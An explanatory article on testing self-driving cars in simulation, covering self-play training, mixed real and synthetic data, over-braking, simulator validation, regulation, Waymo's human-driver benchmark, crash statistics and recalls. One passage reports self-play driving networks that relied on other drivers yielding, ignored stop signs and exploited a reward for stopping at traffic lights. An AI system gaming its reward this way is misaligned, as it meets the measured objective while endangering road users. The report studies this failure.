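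The reported average of more than 3 million km between incidents comes from GIGAFLOW's own traffic, with every driver set to give priority to safety and less random noise than in training. In Waymax, there was one avoidable collision per 880 km or less, since the scenes are each under 100 m long and total at most 4,410 km. The distance between crashes clearly depends on the surrounding traffic, and neither figure is a realistic crash rate. The Waymax scenes contain more interaction than ordinary driving, and bad data contributed to some of the collisions.

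The work took place entirely in simulation, with the perception system mostly absent. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say it cannot support claims about real roads until someone transfers the network to a real vehicle. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to end-to-end policies, which would bring the perception gap back into training.

Self-play also creates a behaviour gap, because when every driver is a copy of the same network, each can learn that the others will give way. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes this problem in networks built on GIGAFLOW's ideas and intended for the streets of Tartu in Estonia. These networks relied too much on other drivers' cooperation, ignored stop signs and exploited the reward for stopping at traffic lights. They handled lane choice and junctions well in the researchers' own tests but did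 worse than GIGAFLOW on CARLA and Waymax. *SPACeR* (2025) also lists the difference from human behaviour among the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

A little human driving can help. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* reports how often self-taught drivers caused collisions in rule-based traffic:

| Maps used for self-play | No human data | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
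|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.8% | 33.1% | 37.3% |
| 100 | 28.9% | 16.8% | 21.8% |
| 1,000 | 5.8% | | |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | | |
| 50,000 | 3.8% | | |

Thirty minutes of human driving cut collisions by 42% with 100 maps, but three hours helped less. Increasing the number of varied maps made a much bigger difference, up to about 10,000 maps. These figures also come from simulation, and rule-following simulated drivers are more forgiving than people.

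### Adding simulated scenes to real ones

Networks that use camera images can train on real and simulated scenes together. The real scenes keep the network adapted to real images, and the simulated ones add situations that nobody recorded.

In *SimScale*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) kept a set of about 100,000 real scenes fixed and added more and more simulated ones. They used neural reconstruction to move the car up to 20 m along the road and 2 m to the side, with simulated traffic that reacted to it. For each new position, they created a path for the network to copy. One method searched for a human path that led back to the original route, while the other used a rule-based planner with access to the true positions of everything in the scene.

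The first method produced 147,000 usable scenes and the second 237,000, so simulated scenes could make up to 60% or 70% of the training set. Performance kept improving as their number grew. The rule-based planner's more adventurous paths worked better than the cautious human ones. The amount of real data stayed the same, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a higher simulated share from that of more data overall.

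Tian and colleagues scored both difficult and ordinary driving. Scores rose by up to 8.6 points on a set of hard scenes and up to 2.9 points on a broad set of 12,146 real scenes. The score is a weighted average of qualities such as progress, comfort and time to collision, multiplied by penalties for collisions, leaving the road, driving the wrong way and running red lights.

The hard set contains 244 real scenes and 4,164 reconstructed ones. The reconstructions use the same technique as the training data, so some of the 8.6 points may come from the network having learned that technique's flaws. The smaller gain is better evidence of improvement on real images because it was measured on a set with no reconstructed scenes, though neither test used a real car.

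Which simulated scenes a network trains on may matter more than how many. *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training* (2026) chose scenes from a large synthetic collection according to how the network performed in closed-loop tests. On a benchmark with real data, two planners trained this way did better than with ordinary mixing of real and synthetic scenes, and they needed fewer synthetic scenes.

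Theocharous and colleagues used a much larger share of dangerous scenes. Their training set contained 4,031 samples from real scenes and 3,789 (48%) from staged near-collisions that required the car to swerve or brake. After this training, SparseDrive's crash rate on NeuroNCAP fell by nearly half, but UniAD's hardly changed.

Part of the reason may be how SparseDrive chooses a path. It starts from a fixed list of typical paths, and the researchers added nine evasive ones to the original 18. A planner may need to be able to output a swerve before more examples of swerving can help. The researchers also froze both planners' perception networks during this extra training. This keeps perception from adapting to flaws in the reconstructed images, but the planning part could still learn to rely on flaws that already affect perception's output.

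### How the methods compare

The results below come from different tests and cannot be ranked by size.

| Method | Part of the gap | Main evidence | Real vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random appearance | perception | one intervention per 220 m | yes, at 20 km/h |
| Shared representation of simulated and real images | perception | one intervention per 700 m | yes, at 20 km/h |
| VISTA | perception, and behaviour when off-centre | no interventions in over 10 km | yes, at 20 km/h |
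| Fitted vehicle model | actuation | little direct evidence for trained networks | model car, for delays only |
| Random vehicle dynamics | actuation | part of GIGAFLOW, with no separate result | no |
| ChauffeurNet's boxes and altered paths | perception and behaviour | 10% collisions with a parked car, against about half | yes, but without figures |
| GIGAFLOW's self-play | behaviour | best results on three benchmarks | no |
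| Mixed data, Tian and colleagues | perception and behaviour | up to 8.6 points on hard scenes and 2.9 on broad ones | no |
| Staged near-collisions, Theocharous and colleagues | behaviour | crashes down from 52.7% to 28.2% for one planner | no |

Mixed-reality testing reproduced the model car's real results better than full simulation did, so it could help check any of these methods before a road test.

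### When hazards teach a car to brake for nothing

Adding dangerous scenes also makes hazards more common in the training data than on real roads. If half the training examples contain a hazard, the network may learn to predict hazards where there are none.

Suppose a shadow at the roadside is 20 times as likely to appear when a pedestrian is about to step out as when nobody is there. If a share h of all moments is hazardous, the odds that the shadow means a pedestrian are 20h/(1 − h). With invented numbers, this gives:

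| Share of hazardous moments | Chance that the shadow means a pedestrian |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000, as on the real road | 0.02% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 50% | 95% |

If a collision counts as 1,000 times as bad as needless hard braking, the car should brake hard when the chance of a collision exceeds about 0.1%. On the real road the chance is lower, so the car should drive on, perhaps a little more slowly. A network trained on any of the three enriched mixtures would brake hard. Such braking can cause a rear-end collision and has already injured robotaxi test drivers.

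Developers can give hazardous examples less weight, as ChauffeurNet did with its altered paths. To match the real odds, hazards in the 50% mixture would need a weight of about 1 in 100,000. They would then influence the network no more on average than they would in ordinary driving data, although the training signal would be less noisy. ChauffeurNet's weight of one tenth was a compromise, and Bansal and colleagues report no results for other weights.

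The share of hazards in the training data matters much less when the evidence is clear. If an image is a million times as likely with a pedestrian in the road as without one, the chance that a pedestrian is there is 91% even at the real-world rate. Developers can therefore reduce needless braking by improving perception and by training on harmless scenes that resemble dangerous ones, such as a person waiting at the kerb or a van that signals but stays in its lane.

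When attacking traffic makes a crash unavoidable, every action leads to an equally bad result, so the network learns nothing about avoiding the crash. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) argues that unrestricted attacks can therefore make a network drive too cautiously, and proposes choosing attacks that the current network can still learn from. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) also warns that selecting scenes for their crash rate may bias training towards the worst cases.

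The experiments with mixed data do not show how common this problem is. Tian and colleagues found an improvement on ordinary scenes, which is encouraging because needless braking would lower the scores for progress and comfort. But many of their simulated scenes only put the car in an unusual position and did not stage an imminent crash. SparseDrive, with its 48% share from near-collisions, got worse after the second round of training, perhaps because it became too cautious or memorised the 100 staged scenes. Theocharous and colleagues tested ordinary driving separately, but only in open loop.

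Needless braking is much easier to measure on the road than crash avoidance. To show with 95% confidence that a new version brakes hard needlessly less than once per 1,000 km, a developer needs about 3,000 km without needless hard braking. A small fleet can cover that in a few days. Developers will still rely mainly on simulation and dummies to test whether the same version has become better at avoiding a child who runs into the road.

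## When do simulated results count as evidence of safety?

Passing a simulated test is evidence of safety only if the developer has compared the simulator with real runs of the same kind. A simulator that predicts stopping distances on dry asphalt to within half a metre may still be useless for judging how a car merges, so developers have to validate it separately for each claim they want it to support.

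### Validating one braking test

In the earlier example, a child steps out from behind a parked car. A developer wants to test new software on this situation in simulation instead of on the track. A claim precise enough to check would be that the real car stops in time whenever the simulated car does, with a child dummy walking at 5 km/h, on dry asphalt in daylight and at car speeds of 30 to 60 km/h.

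The developer then plans the matching track runs, with the same software, dummy and parked cars. It should fix the list of runs before seeing any results, because otherwise it could keep only those that happen to agree with the simulation. Many of the runs should be close to the point where the car barely stops in time, since a small simulator error can change the result there. Runs that engineers used to adjust the simulator don't count as evidence, because the simulator already fits them.

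The developer also sets the tolerances in advance. Suppose it accepts an error of 0.05 seconds in when braking starts and 0.5 m/s² in how hard the car brakes. At speed v, braking 0.05 seconds late moves the stopping point by 0.05v. If the real car decelerates at 8.5 m/s² and the simulated one at 9 m/s², the real car needs an extra v²/2 × (1/8.5 − 1/9). The sum is the largest error the tolerances allow, and a simulated stop should count only if it leaves more room than that. With the distances from the earlier example and a delay of 0.4 seconds, the figures are:

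| Speed | Room left in simulation | Largest error allowed | Does the simulated stop count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.2 m | 0.6 m | yes |
| 40 km/h | 3.9 m | 1.0 m | yes |
| 50 km/h | 2.7 m | 1.3 m | yes |
| 60 km/h | 0.7 m | 1.7 m | no |

A simulator that meets both tolerances could still show the car stopping in time from 60 km/h when the real car would hit the child. The developer has to test that speed on the track or build a more accurate simulator.

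To compare the sensor data, engineers run the perception network on recorded and simulated data from the same positions and check when and where it first detects the dummy. To compare the vehicle's motion, they send identical brake commands to the real and simulated cars. After these two checks, they let the software drive both cars and compare the verdicts. If they compared only the verdicts, they could miss a late detection in the simulation that overly strong simulated brakes had made up for.

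RAND's formula for miles without a death can also be applied to runs without a wrong verdict. If the real car stops in all of 59 runs in which the simulated car stopped, the developer can rule out a false-confidence rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. Those 59 runs would take 10 to 15 hours on the track at the pace of the GoMentum tests. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 runs. The runs also have to differ enough to count as separate evidence, so 59 repeats at 40 km/h would not be enough.

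If all the simulated results match the real ones, the developer can trust simulated stops at speeds from 30 to 50 km/h in those conditions. That range can reasonably include 45 km/h even if nobody tested that speed. Rain changes both the camera images and the tires' grip, so stops in rain need separate test runs.

Software updates are harder to deal with, because the simulator is meant to save the developer from returning to the track after each one. The brake comparison remains valid if the brakes and their controls haven't changed. A retrained perception network may respond differently to simulated images, but engineers can repeat the perception comparison on the old track recordings without driving again. They would still need a few new closed-loop runs on the track to confirm that its verdicts agree with the simulator's.

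### What regulators require of simulation

Since 2022, the EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 has set conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers can use simulated results as evidence if they show that the simulation tools are credible. The assessment covers what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce physical data, whether the data and algorithms are sound, what training the users need and whether the tools suit the purpose. The regulation sets no single accuracy figure for all simulators, so the tolerances depend on the claim the results are used to support.

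On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the rules require a safety management system and a safety case, which documents the argument and evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. ERTICO, a European transport-technology partnership, highlights the requirement for "credible testing" with simulation tools.

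There are two sets of rules. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, reports that it covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries have to write into their own law. The second matters for the United States, which takes part in that system but not in mutual recognition. The proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires simulation, track tests, real-world tests and monitoring after the vehicles enter service.

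A new UN regulation normally takes effect at least six months after the UN notifies member countries, so Regulation 185 is unlikely to apply before early 2027. In May 2026 the working group was still drafting guidance with explanations and examples, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The international motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them the beginning of an evolving framework, not a "definitive validation" of the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

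American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard yet covers how well a driverless car drives. In July 2026 NHTSA said it was speeding up work on the first such performance standards, according to an opinion piece in Streetsblog. Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* reports that the agency aims to finish the standards before President Trump's current term ends in January 2029. It is not yet clear what they will require of simulation.

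### How a simulated driver can stand in for a human

Even an accurate simulation shows only what the car would do. Some crashes are unavoidable, so testers also need a standard for which ones a car should avoid. Waymo uses a model of a human driver as that standard, for example in its study of the Chandler crashes.

The model in that study has no fixed reaction time. Waymo (2022) explains that reaction time starts when events surprise the driver, and that a sudden surprise produces a faster response than a gradual one. Waymo describes this driver as one "that does not exist in the human population", because it is always attentive.

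*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Communications*) presents a successor to the earlier model. Waymo (2026) calls it the Reference Driver and uses it to assess how well its software avoids crashes. The earlier model started from the software's speed and position before the conflict, whereas Waymo says the Reference Driver can also represent how a careful driver avoids getting into a conflict.

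The model estimates distance and speed from how large another car appears. A car of width W at distance D fills an angle of about W/D in the driver's view. If the gap closes at speed v, that angle grows at a rate of about Wv/D². The model does not detect growth slower than a threshold rate, so at twice the distance the gap has to close four times as fast before the model responds.

The model then calculates many possible paths for the other car. It favours paths that follow the rules, such as staying in lane, until the other car breaks a rule. It scores its current plan by how well the expected outcome matches a driver's preferences, and treats a poor score as surprise. These preferences include keeping up speed, staying in lane, avoiding hard braking and not crashing.

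Surprise adds up over time, and the model chooses a new plan when the total reaches a fixed limit. If the limit is 1, the model chooses a new plan after half a second when surprise builds at 2 per second, and after two seconds when it builds at 0.5 per second. The model compares only a limited number of plans, since people have little time to think in an emergency. Moving the foot from the accelerator to the brake takes another 0.2 seconds.

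In one run, the model was driving at 54 km/h, 1.5 seconds behind another car, when that car braked hard. The model took 0.6 seconds to register the braking, another 0.6 seconds to reach the limit and 0.2 seconds to change pedals, so it started to slow down after 1.4 seconds.

### How well does the Reference Driver match people?

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human drivers in three situations. They adjusted the model's settings by hand to fit the first two and left the settings unchanged for the third, an intersection.

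| Situation | Human data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | earlier studies of braking times, and recordings of real driving | similar response times and braking strength |
| Oncoming car enters the lane | driving simulator in Leeds, 21 or 22 people per variant | similar outcomes, but steering at least half a second late in one variant |
| Car turns into the lane without giving way | driving simulator in Guelph, Canada, 26 people per variant | median response times mostly within 0.2 seconds |

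The intersection result is the best evidence, because the researchers had not fitted the model to it, but the test was small. The human benchmarks for both the intersection and the oncoming car came from driving simulators, where people may react differently than they would on real roads because a crash can't hurt them.

Four of the seven authors work at Waymo, which raises the objection that a developer has built the benchmark for its own cars. The human model's settings can greatly change how often it crashes. In one variant with an oncoming car, it crashed in 82.3% of runs. When the researchers let it evaluate ten times as many plans, it crashed in 51.6%. When they removed the uncertainty from its predictions of the other car's path, it avoided every crash with the oncoming car and at the intersection. A developer could therefore make its software look better by choosing settings that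 make the human model crash more often.

The human data limit this freedom. Most of the volunteers in Leeds also crashed in that variant, so a model that never crashed would describe people poorly. Waymo presents the Reference Driver as "careful and competent", but the published settings reproduce the behaviour of ordinary volunteers, including their crashes. A regulator might therefore reasonably want a stricter standard.

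Waymo has released research code for the model under a non-commercial licence, so academics can try other settings. To check how the cars compare with the model, they would also need Waymo's driving software, or at least its results in the same scenarios.

The published model is not ready for every test either. Schumann and colleagues tested it only with one other vehicle, which never reacted. The model does not include weather or glare, and the researchers say it needs to better represent how drivers notice sideways movement, such as a pedestrian entering the street. It would therefore be a doubtful benchmark for the child who steps out from behind a parked car.

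### Waymo's crash record on real roads

Real crashes provide a check that does not depend on a simulator or a model of a human. In July 2026 IIHS published a study of crashes from 2021 to 2024 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. They had 81% fewer injury crashes.

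The researchers had to adjust the figures to make them comparable, because companies in those years had to report even minor incidents, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The team removed duplicates and irrelevant reports, then judged from the damage and injuries whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 22% of the 736 crashes that happened with the automation switched on. These included 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06 per million miles, Smart Cities Dive reports.

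With only 64 crashes, a rough 95% interval that accounts only for chance is 60% to 76% fewer crashes, so the overall advantage is clear. Results varied widely between cities, with Waymo's crash rate 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

Some biases remain, and they do not all favour Waymo. Its cars carry expensive sensors, so a light bump is more likely to cause enough damage to count. But the cars often drive empty, so fewer people can be injured. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Waymo's driverless cars also did not use motorways during the study period, although 22% of police-reported human crashes happen there. The study provides almost no evidence about deaths, because at the national rate human drivers would average only about half a death in 50 million miles.

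IIHS measured the combined effect of everything Waymo does, including track tests, supervised driving and limits on where the cars go. Its figures cannot show how much simulation contributed or whether Waymo's simulated crash rates were right. Waymo could test its simulated rates by publishing a predicted crash rate for a new city before starting a driverless service there. At Waymo's average rate, ten million miles would produce about 13 police-reportable crashes, which is usually enough to reveal a prediction that was wrong by a factor of two.

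### The flood recall

In February 2026 Waymo's presentation of its world model included a simulated flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. On 20 April an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, and the water swept it away (The Washington Times, 2026). Nobody was hurt. These two events don't show that Waymo had practised floods in simulation and that the practice had failed.

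The recall documents do not establish this. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and continued at reduced speed on a road with a 40 mph limit. Its failure to stop was therefore not simply a failure to detect the water. Waymo left the field for the cause blank.

Waymo restricted driving that day at times and places where flooding on faster roads was more likely. On 24 April, its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The submission date on the filing is 6 May, but NHTSA's letter to Waymo (NHTSA, 2026) gives 1 May and The Next Web (2026) gives 30 April. Waymo was still developing a permanent fix at that point.

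Waymo's presentation contained no driving results for the simulated flood. The company may never have tested a fast flooded road, or its simulated car may have passed a test that it should have failed. The developers may also have decided that slowing down was good enough, since most standing water is shallow. To test whether slowing down is enough, the simulator needs a water depth and a way to calculate when the car loses grip or floats, as well as realistic images. The incident does show that a car may mishandle a hazard that its developers can simulate.

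### Closed roads and smoke

Another Waymo recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could enter closed sections of motorway and drive through roadworks at speed. In Phoenix, one car drove past signs for a closed slip road on 11 April 2026, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had introduced operational measures to improve how the cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

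In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the problem to software that failed to recognise the roadworks, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Better simulated images might help the software recognise roadworks but would not correct its priorities. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and resumed motorway driving on 25 June.

Zoox recalled 105 self-driving cars because their software might not detect heavy smoke. On 20 June 2026 one of its empty cars entered a smoke-covered fire scene where nobody had yet put out cones. It braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and later reversed with remote guidance. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox found no other such event. It released new software to all the affected cars on 15 July. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may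 not detect smoke* (2026) reports that earlier in July America's top vehicle safety official had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers.

These recalls are consistent with the IIHS study, which covers an earlier period and excludes motorways. A car can drive through roadworks without hitting anything, so many such failures don't appear in crash statistics. The Phoenix and San Francisco incidents also show why a gap in testing matters more for a fleet than for individual drivers, since several cars running similar software can make the same mistake on the same day.

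### Who should be able to check the evidence?

Developers have a strong case for using simulation, because they cannot wait for a tornado or a flood to test each new version of their software. When Waymo presented its world model, its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, and the company said its software had driven billions in simulation. Simulation is particularly useful for finding faults, because engineers can investigate a simulated failure before anyone gets hurt, though it may turn out to be a false alarm.

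Simulation must meet a higher standard when it is used to show that a car is safe, because an undetected error could put people at risk. If the developer chooses the scenarios, simulator, tolerances and human benchmark, and decides which results to publish, outsiders have little basis for judging a claimed pass rate. They don't necessarily need the source code, but the Streetsblog piece argues that regulators need evidence that a car recognises unusual situations, responds safely and lets authorised people intervene.

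For simulation, that evidence would include every matched pair of simulated and real runs, even those that disagreed, along with the software versions and the tolerances the developer set beforehand. Researchers would also need to know how far the cars drive. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because the other companies do not publish their mileage.

Publishing all the scenarios would let developers train their software on them. An independent laboratory could avoid this by keeping some scenarios secret, asking the developer for simulated predictions and then testing a random selection on a track. Euro NCAP already does random checks for emergency braking, and a manufacturer loses points if its predictions are wrong. A laboratory could do the same for driverless cars at roadworks or beside a stopped school bus. For a deep flood or a head-on collision at motorway speed, it would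 have to check the sensor data, vehicle physics and driving decisions in separate, safer tests, and the combined result would be less certain.
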